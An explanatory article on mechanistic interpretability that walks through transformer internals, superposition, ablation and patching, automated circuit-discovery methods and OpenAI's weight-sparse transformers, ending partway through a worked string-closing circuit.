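# Mechanistic interpretability of sparse neural networks: what circuit explanations can and cannot establish

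## Transformers, circuits and the aim of reverse-engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections over a great many examples, so the engineers who build a network know its layout but not the procedure it ends up following. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input are called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up every weight and record every activation, but it is hard to explain how these numbers produce the outputs.

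In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, which is why the field calls it reverse-engineering. The alternative is to study only behaviour, by feeding in inputs and checking outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks can give identical answers on a test but compute them differently, one by a general rule and the other by a shortcut that fails when the inputs change.

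Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The most detailed explanations come from small transformers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Most of these models have eight layers, and the description below uses their dimensions to give a sense of scale.

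### Inside a small transformer

A decoder-only transformer predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (2,048 tokens in the OpenAI models). An embedding table then replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model keeps one such list, called the residual stream, for every token position, and each entry in the list is a channel. The OpenAI models mostly have 2,048 channels; large models can have tens of thousands.

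Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron). Neither block overwrites the stream. It computes something from the stream's current contents and adds the result. If r is the stream on entering a layer, then

r′ = r + attention(r)
r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

and r″ goes on to the next layer. The stream is therefore a running sum: the original embedding plus everything that every block has added so far. In the field's vocabulary a block "reads" from the stream when it takes weighted sums of the channels, and "writes" to it when it adds to them. A value that layer 2 writes can sit in its channel until layer 7 reads it. This additive layout is a large part of what makes transformers inviting to take apart, since each block's contribution is a separate term in the sum.

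An attention block moves information between token positions using several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes three short lists of numbers from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at that position and at each earlier one by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 3, 0 and 0 become about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head averages the values using those weights, passes the average through an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that the queries and keys, which determine where information comes from, can be analysed separately from the values, which determine what information the head moves.

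The MLP block processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as there are channels. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the channels, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron multiplies the result, called its activation, by its outgoing weights and adds the products back to the channels.

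Before a block reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the channels to a standard overall size. This complicates reverse-engineering because the effect of one channel then depends a little on all the others. Researchers usually fold most of the step into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a scaling factor that varies with the input. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, a variant that divides the channels without subtracting their mean, so a channel holding zero stays at zero.

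After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 50%, 0.15 when it is 86%, and 0 when it is 100%.

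For tasks with two candidate answers, researchers often track the logit difference instead, which is the logit of one candidate minus that of the other. If all other tokens have negligible probability, a difference of 0 means the two candidates are equally likely, and a difference of 2 means the first has a probability of about 88%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour this measure, partly because parts of a transformer add to the logits much as they add to the residual stream.

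### Nodes, edges and circuits

A transformer with no layers is easy to reverse-engineer because it can only embed a token and unembed it. Multiplying the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table that lists, for each token, the score of every possible next token. The table fully describes what the model does and how it does it. At best, the model can match how often one token follows another in its training data, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

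The number of routes from input to output grows rapidly as layers are added. Researchers therefore usually study a single behaviour, which they define with a task distribution, the set of prompts on which they look for an explanation and score it. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts (nodes) and connections (edges) offered as the explanation of that behaviour.

In an invented example, a model reading code must choose between a round and a square closing bracket. An earlier attention head has written 2 to channel 3 if the open bracket is round, and 0 if it is square. One neuron reads channel 3 with a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, applies ReLU, and writes to channel 8 with a weight of 1. Its activation is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 for round brackets. For square brackets the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A higher value in channel 8 raises the logit of the round closing bracket.

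Gao and colleagues define a node as a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a residual channel at a point where a block reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The bracket circuit's three nodes are channel 3 where the neuron reads from it, the neuron itself, and channel 8 where the neuron writes to it. Its two edges are the weights 2 and 1. A fuller circuit would also include the head that wrote to channel 3.

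Other studies use much larger units. In a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found a pair of heads that continues repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. At each position, the first head writes information about the previous token. The second head uses that information to find the position after the earlier B, and raises the logit of the token there. This circuit has two nodes and one edge if each head is a node, but the same mechanism would be far bigger if each channel were a node.

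A circuit's size means little unless the reader knows what was counted, and even two studies of neurons may count differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts one neuron at two token positions as two nodes, while the OpenAI group counts it as one.

### Why ordinary models are hard to read

In a dense model, meaning an ordinary network in which almost all weights are nonzero, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel, which creates a great many edges. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. They are much harder to label than monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single thing.

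The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in a tiny network trained to compress five features (properties of the input) into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

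Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers at about 31% strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. A nonlinear function can filter out some of this interference, and if features are rarely active, two are seldom active at once. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical regime as one where few features are active at a time, there are many more neurons than active features, and there are many more features in total than neurons. Some neurons therefore have to help represent several features.

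Elhage and colleagues later suggested that the networks people train are noisy simulations of much larger networks with few connections. If so, researchers might try to train the larger, sparser network directly. This idea is a large part of the argument for weight-sparse models.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, so finding them does not prove superposition. Dense models are also less opaque than the hypothesis implies. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a dense Meta model with eight billion weights, makes a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). About 200 MLP neurons were enough for a near-perfect score on their tests. This circuit was as compact as those they got from sparse autoencoders, which are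 auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a long list of features with few active at once.

Circuits were about a hundred times smaller when they used the neurons' own activations than when they used the MLP block's output, where the outgoing weights have already mixed the neurons together. There is some reason to treat individual neurons as natural units, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. There is no similar reason to treat the channels of a dense model's residual stream that way, since one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

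### Kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" has several meanings in this literature. Weight sparsity means that most of a network's weights are exactly zero on every input, so each neuron has few connections. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Activation sparsity means that few neurons or features are active on any one input, though a different few may be active on the next. The same models also have mild activation sparsity, with about one activation in four nonzero where the design enforces a limit.

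A mixture-of-experts model splits its MLP blocks into many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Developers often call such models sparse for this reason, but nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero, so the models are dense in the terms used here. The word "sparse" can also describe models trained so that each attention head draws on only a few tokens. When Arora and colleagues call circuits sparse, they mean that the circuits are small; the model containing them is dense.

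### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means replacing a part's activation with another value and observing how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of texts, on the reasoning that zero is arbitrary and may be a value the part rarely takes. Resampling uses the part's activation from another input. Researchers can ablate a single node, a whole circuit, or everything outside the circuit.

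The bracket neuron shows that the choice matters. If the rest of the model contributes −1 to the logit difference between the round and square closing brackets, the difference is the neuron's activation minus 1. If half the prompts call for each bracket, the neuron's average activation is 1.5. A positive number in the table means the model picks the round bracket.

| Neuron's activation | Logit difference, round prompt | Logit difference, square prompt |
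|---|---|---|
| Untouched (3 or 0) | +2 | −1 |
| Set to zero | −1 | −1 |
| Set to its mean, 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Copied from the other prompt | −1 | +2 |

Setting the neuron to zero makes the model always pick the square bracket, so it fails only on the round prompts. Setting it to its mean makes the model always pick the round bracket, so it fails only on the square prompts. Resampling from a randomly chosen prompt leaves the activation unchanged half the time and otherwise gives the result in the last row of the table. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that such choices of method and metric can change the conclusion in real models too.

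Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for people outside the field, explains the procedure with two prompts and three runs. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, it gets the Colosseum prompt again, but with one activation replaced by its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

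The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between the English sentence about the Colosseum and its Italian translation would instead locate where the model represents the language of the text. Patching will not reveal a part that behaves identically on both prompts, however much the task depends on it.

In the last row of the table, patching the square prompt's activation into the round prompt breaks the correct answer, which is evidence that the neuron was necessary there. The opposite test copies an activation into a prompt where the behaviour is missing. If the behaviour returns, that is evidence of sufficiency. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a second neuron did the same job in parallel, knocking out one would change little, but restoring either might be enough.

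### What a circuit may be used to claim

Published circuits tend to come with a diagram, some ablation scores and a written description, and readers can draw different conclusions from them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit to a chatbot's activations that makes it refuse requests. The experiment supports the claim that this edit changes refusals under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the edited location is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the edit would work against new ways of getting around refusals.

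*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist with a similar aim. It has separate entries for sufficiency, necessity, unseen data, comparison with a null baseline and stability across random seeds. The paper demonstrates the checklist on a toy explanation, which passes most entries but fails on stability.

Six claims need to be kept apart. In terms of the bracket circuit, they are:

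1. The circuit suffices. With everything else in the model ablated, these parts still choose the right bracket.
2. The model uses it. When the whole network runs normally, its choice of bracket comes about through these parts, and ablating them spoils it.
3. It is the only one. No other set of parts would account for the behaviour equally well.
4. Its parts mean what the description says. Channel 3 stands for "the open bracket is round", and not for something that merely goes along with round brackets in the test prompts, such as a function call.
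5. It holds on new inputs, for instance longer programs, unusual formatting or another programming language.
6. The researchers now understand the model.

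## How circuits are found in small transformers

### The induction head, token by token

Elhage and colleagues found the simplest circuit with a recognisable function, a pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. Researchers call the first a previous-token head and the second an induction head. For example, a model with two attention layers might receive the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", split into the tokens "Vernon", "Durs", "ley", "and", "Petunia" and "Durs". The correct next token is "ley".

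1. In the first layer, the previous-token head at position 3 ("ley") attends to position 2 and writes a trace of "Durs" into the residual stream at position 3. It does the same everywhere, so position 4 ("and") receives a trace of "ley".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 6 forms its query from the current token, "Durs". Its keys come from the traces that the first head left, so the best match is at position 3.
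3. The softmax puts most of the head's attention on position 3. The value there carries the token "ley", and the head's output raises the logit of "ley".

At position 2, where "Durs" first appeared, the induction head had no matching key and nothing useful to copy. A single layer cannot do this because position 3 contains no information about the preceding token until the first head has run.

Induction heads work for any repeated token, even in sequences that were not in the training data. Researchers therefore test for them by repeating a random sequence of tokens. They check whether a head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

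### A circuit found by hand

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this test in *Interpretability in the Wild* while mapping a much larger circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

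Each prompt has a counterfactual that uses the same sentence template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing marks either of the first two as the answer. Because the grammar stays the same, the search cannot find the parts of the model that predict that a name should come next.

The main tool was path patching, a form of activation patching that limits a change to chosen paths through the model. The model runs on the original prompt, but a chosen later component receives one head's output from a counterfactual prompt. The change can reach that component directly or through MLPs, but not through other attention heads. This separates the head's direct effect on the component from effects that pass through other heads.

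The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. Patching the path from each head to the logits showed that three heads in late layers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbering layers and heads from zero) most strongly supported the right answer. These heads attended mainly to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

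The researchers next asked why these "name movers" attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Path patching into the values of those four heads then identified heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Where it acts | Role |
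|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and signal the same position |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | The final word | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
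| Name movers | The final word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | The final word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The final word | Copy the name if the regular name movers are ablated |

The induction heads in this circuit output a pointer to where "John" first appeared, whereas an ordinary induction head would predict the next token. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce this pointer. The purpose of the negative name movers is also uncertain, though the researchers guessed that these heads limit the model's loss when it is confidently wrong.

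When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on the counterfactual prompts, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. This tested only the attention heads, since they left all the MLP blocks running. Ablating the MLPs one at a time did little damage, except for the first. Ablating all the later MLPs together made the model fail, so they do something for the task that the circuit does not describe.

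### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) divides the search for a circuit into three steps. The researcher chooses a behaviour, with prompts and a metric, then decides what counts as a part of the network, and finally runs patching experiments until only the necessary parts remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the third step. The researcher still has to work out what each remaining part does.

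ACDC's nodes are usually attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Because the residual stream is a sum, each node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, and each term in that sum is an edge. These edges differ from the individual weights that Gao and colleagues count. Ablating an edge means replacing its term with a counterfactual value while other nodes still receive the original. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 such edges when a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs.

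The algorithm compares outputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. It runs as follows:

1. Start with the whole network as the candidate circuit, and visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, ablate one incoming edge and run the model.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
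4. Continue until every edge has had its turn. The edges left are the circuit.

Each test in ACDC requires a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), so the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of edges. The search is greedy, meaning it never revisits a decision. If two edges do the same job and either is enough, ACDC can discard the first one it tests and keep the second, so the circuit it finds can depend on the order of testing.

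ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small favours endings from 18 upwards. The metric is the probability of valid endings minus the probability of invalid ones, and the counterfactual prompts use start years ending in 01, which rule out almost no endings. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. All 68 were in a circuit that other researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

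That circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues coded it, so ACDC returned about a quarter of them. It may have missed the others, or the circuit may never have needed them, since the coded version connects every member of one group to every member of the next. ACDC's success also depended on its settings. The 68-edge run used the probability metric instead of KL divergence. Across all thresholds, that metric had a recovery score of 0.46, measured as the area under a curve of true against false positives, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. KL divergence scored 0.85.

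### Attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients, which tell how fast a metric changes as an activation changes. For an edge from part u to part v, the estimated effect of ablation on a metric L is

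(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the counterfactual, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L with respect to v's input. The score is a first-order approximation, which treats the metric as linear. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass (the calculation that yields gradients in training). The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

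EAP's scores can be poor estimates of the true patching effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in those effects. EAP's circuits still matched the hand-found ones better than ACDC's did on two of three tasks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this is because a method can estimate the size of each effect poorly and still rank the important edges near the top.

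Flat stretches are a more serious problem. The gradient of a ReLU neuron is zero whenever the neuron is off, even if a larger input would turn it on. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps and averages the gradient over the blends:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

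In this formula, z and z′ without subscripts are the embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP, but the amount still does not depend on the number of edges.

The bracket neuron from the previous section shows the difference. It computes ReLU(2c − 1), where c is the value of channel 3, and the logit difference increases by the same amount as the neuron's activation. Suppose channel 3 is the input being blended.

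| Patch | True change in logit difference | EAP | EAP-IG, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square prompt, channel 3 from 0 to 2 | +3 | 0 | +2.4 |
| Round prompt, channel 3 from 2 to 0 | −3 | −4 | −3.2 |

EAP misses the neuron's effect entirely on the square prompt and overestimates it on the round one. For a similar reason, EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric. An unablated model has zero divergence from itself, which is the minimum, so every gradient there is zero. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because most of its gradients come from blended inputs.

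On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. The gap was widest on tasks such as subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and the task needs that edge. But on IOI, scored by logit difference, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by true patching effects passed 80%.

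### Learned masks

ACDC and attribution patching both judge edges one at a time. An alternative is to train the selection as a whole. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, froze the weights of BERT, a Google language model, and attached an adjustable mask between 0 and 1 to its weights, neurons or whole weight matrices. They trained the masks, along with a small classifier on top, to minimise

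task loss + λ × (expected share of masks above zero)

A larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. To find out whether BERT had learned grammar, the researchers repeated the search on a BERT with randomly reset layers. On a test of which words depend on which, the subnetworks scored 87 in the trained model and 54 in the reset one.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) moved the masks to edges. Each part receives, from every earlier part, z times the original output plus (1 − z) times the counterfactual output, where z is the mask on that edge. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model while pushing the masks towards a target sparsity. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1. Gao and colleagues also use learned masks to prune their weight-sparse models.

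Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates, with circuits that left out 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

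Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance at this size. The comparison did not include EAP-IG. The three methods were much closer to one another when the prompts came from a single template.

Edge Pruning also scales to larger models, but it needs extra memory because each component receives its own mix of the outputs of all earlier components. The team used 32 high-end graphics processors to apply it to CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model with 3.9 million edges under this scheme. On true-or-false logic puzzles posed with three worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87%, compared with 89% for the full model. The team examined only a small region of the circuit in detail because even a circuit this sparse is hard to interpret.

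### Choices made before the search

Each of these methods depends on several human decisions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that a circuit depends on the data, metric, threshold and direction of patching, but researchers usually report it as a single fixed object.

The choice of counterfactual prompts determines what an experiment tests and can affect which parts of a circuit it reveals. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names in an IOI sentence. Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John" to another name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Both changes remove the clue that identifies the answer, but they hold different things constant.

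The choice of nodes limits what a circuit can show. In the Python documentation model, one attention head does two different jobs at two token positions. Researchers working by hand had separated the jobs by treating each position as its own node. Conmy and colleagues merged the positions to save time, so ACDC's circuit could not show the two jobs separately.

ACDC did not find the negative name movers in IOI at any threshold when the metric was logit difference, because removing them improves the score. KL divergence penalizes any change in the model's output, so ACDC did find them with that metric, but only at very low thresholds. At τ = 0.0575 it returned a circuit of nine heads, all from the one found by hand. Lowering τ to 0.004 produced a circuit of 443 edges, which included negative name movers and several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

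### Which methods lead now

EAP-IG is the usual starting point. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark covering four language models, found it the best method on average, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes several families of methods, recommends it as the default. Combinations of methods can do better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark in which one strong entry averaged the scores of three EAP variants and Edge Pruning. Another entry resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose EAP-IG scores kept changing sign.

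Newer methods are designed to remove some of the manual work. *IBCircuit* (2026) restricts how much information the network's parts can pass on, so it needs no hand-written counterfactual prompts. It beat ACDC and EAP on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks.

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good decisions, to learn the search procedure. EAP-IG first cuts GPT-2 small's graph to its 3,000 top-scoring edges. At each step, the program removes a batch of up to 30 edges, removes all edges leaving one component, or stops. It receives a reward for each edge it removes and a heavy penalty if the circuit's output differs too much from the model's.

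After training on twelve versions of three tasks, the program could prune circuits for seven tasks it had never seen. Earlier work had identified the important components for six of these tasks, and the circuits contained all or nearly all of them. Another 80 rounds of training on each new task made the circuits smaller and generally more accurate.

In a model as small as GPT-2 small, ACDC, the slow edge-by-edge search from 2023, can still find the most compact circuit. Khadka compared circuits that recovered about 90% of the model's behaviour, measured by KL divergence, and ACDC's were smaller than the trained program's on nine of ten tasks. For IOI, ACDC needed 211 edges, EAP-IG 1,000 and the program 1,123. On one simple logic task, ACDC needed 108 and the program 290, while EAP-IG fell just short of the target even with all 3,000 edges. ACDC took between about 3,400 and 20,000 forward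 passes per task, against roughly 2,500 for the program, but the program's initial training took another 600,000.

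## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

The search methods described so far take a trained model as given. In a dense model, a successful search can still return a circuit with too many connections to read, as Edge Pruning did with CodeLlama-13B. Gao and colleagues instead changed the training so that the finished model has few connections.

Researchers trained transformers with mostly zero weights to pursue the idea that a larger network with few connections might avoid superposition. Having few nonzero weights should push a network to keep its concepts separate, because writing a concept to one channel takes one weight and spreading it over twenty takes twenty. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the plan as using many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. Cammarata disputes the premise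 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition.

### How the training works

The models use GPT-2's architecture with some changes. The team trained them on about 35 billion tokens of Python code generated with two of OpenAI's larger language models. Ten billion of those tokens are especially simple, repetitive code, and the rest are closer to ordinary Python.

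At each training step, a standard optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. The training program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. For example, if a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the program kept half, the result would be 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The program keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, and it applies the rule to the embedding table and the biases too. The optimiser still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight can come back if an update makes it large enough to be among those kept.

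Training starts with a fully dense model. The share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models) until it reaches the target, which is about one in a thousand for the sparsest models. This gradual reduction, called annealing, helped only when the team also raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, as the number of nonzero weights fell. The team also capped the size of the gradients, because training was otherwise unstable, and kept at least four nonzero weights for each neuron and attention channel so that fewer neurons would become permanently inactive.

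A separate rule lets only the largest quarter of activations, by absolute value, pass through at each point where the model has nodes. The team found that some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

Some design choices are mainly meant to keep circuits readable. The model has one dense component, a table of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers that adds a score for every possible next token given the current one. The same kind of table fully describes a transformer with no layers. Its meaning is obvious, so it hardly makes the model harder to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens tend to follow which. Attention heads have only 16 channels each, compared with 64 in GPT-2 small, because smaller heads seemed less polysemantic.

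Training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss (the loss on general Python code) but generally made the circuits larger.

### Pruning the model down to one task

To measure how readable a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. The prompts come in pairs with opposite answers. In one task, the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the two prompts differ only in the opening mark. In another, it continues a loop header with `in` if the loop began with `for`, or with a colon if it began with `while`. In a third, it chooses between reading and writing a file based on the file's name.

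For each task, the team pruned the model to the smallest circuit they could find that still performed well. The method learns a mask for every node, as Cao and colleagues did for BERT. Each node i has an adjustable number τᵢ, and the mask mᵢ is 1 if τᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. The node's activation xᵢ then becomes

mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the node's average activation over the pretraining data. A node with a mask of 1 works normally, and a node with a mask of 0 is frozen at its average. The same masks apply to every prompt and every token position, so Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as global, in contrast to methods that produce a separate circuit for each prompt.

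As in Cao and colleagues' method, training minimises the task loss plus a penalty for size, here a fixed amount for each node kept. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this, because a mask that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move τᵢ. The team therefore used a surrogate gradient. The mask is a hard 0 or 1 when the model runs forwards, but the program calculates gradients as if the mask were a smooth S-shaped curve, which does have a slope.

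After training, the program searches for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Before checking the loss, it fits a scale and a shift for the circuit's final logits. This adjustment can decide whether a circuit passes. If only the two candidate answers matter, a circuit that always favours the right one by a logit difference of 1 has a loss of 0.31 and fails. Doubling its logits lowers the loss to 0.13, so it passes with the same parts. The authors say it is unclear whether the adjustment is principled in general.

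Because the objective rewards task performance and not similarity to the full model, a low loss alone does not show that the circuit works the way the full model does. The search is also imperfect, and its results were poor until the team tuned the settings, which took 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. A published circuit size is therefore the smallest the search found, and a smaller circuit may exist.

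Freezing nodes at their average over all the training data is a stricter test than the one Wang and colleagues used for indirect object identification. They averaged over prompts with the same sentence template, so their averages still contained some information about the task, unlike an average over arbitrary Python code.

Gao and colleagues also tried activation patching between the two prompts of a pair, which gave better scores but unsatisfying circuits. One task is to determine whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching between them leaves the name unchanged, so the search misses the parts of the model that carry it. Mean ablation removes the name unless the circuit includes those parts.

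### Smaller circuits at the same loss

The main result is that circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges, averaged over the tasks, as circuits in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The ratio was roughly the same for strict and lenient target losses, and the team could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges.

Part of this gap comes from how edges are counted. The method removes nodes, then counts every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes as an edge. If ten channels and ten neurons that read from them survive in a dense model, they have 100 edges between them. In a sparse model, most of those weights would be zero, so the same number of nodes would have far fewer edges. Counting edges is still sensible, because each one is a connection that someone has to explain. But the 16-fold difference in edges does not imply a 16-fold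 difference in neurons and channels. The two models are also matched only on loss, and the sparse one takes far more compute to train.

The team then ran the opposite test, ablating only the nodes in the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, which is evidence that the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient, as the pruning result had suggested. Removing larger circuits hurt performance slightly more.

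The experiments also varied the size and sparsity of the models:

- With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss.
- With the number of nonzero weights fixed, making the model wider improved both. The wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron.

The second result is more encouraging because it means that greater capability does not always require larger circuits. The gains came from models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the team had trouble keeping larger models interpretable. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their November 2026 survey.

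### Closing a string

A small circuit might still be impossible to understand, so the team also studied three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about one researcher-day on each circuit. The clearest result is for the circuit that closes strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

It comes from an older model with 118 million weights in total, according to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the released code. The training method differed slightly from the one described above. The prompt contains a string that opens with `("` or `('`, each of which is a single token, and the model must close it with `")` or `')`. Counting layers from zero, the circuit works as follows:

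1. The embedding table marks double quotes in one residual channel and single quotes in another.
2. Two neurons in the layer 0 MLP read these channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a quote type classifier, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Each neuron writes its result to its own residual channel.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to whichever earlier token has a high key, which is the opening quote.
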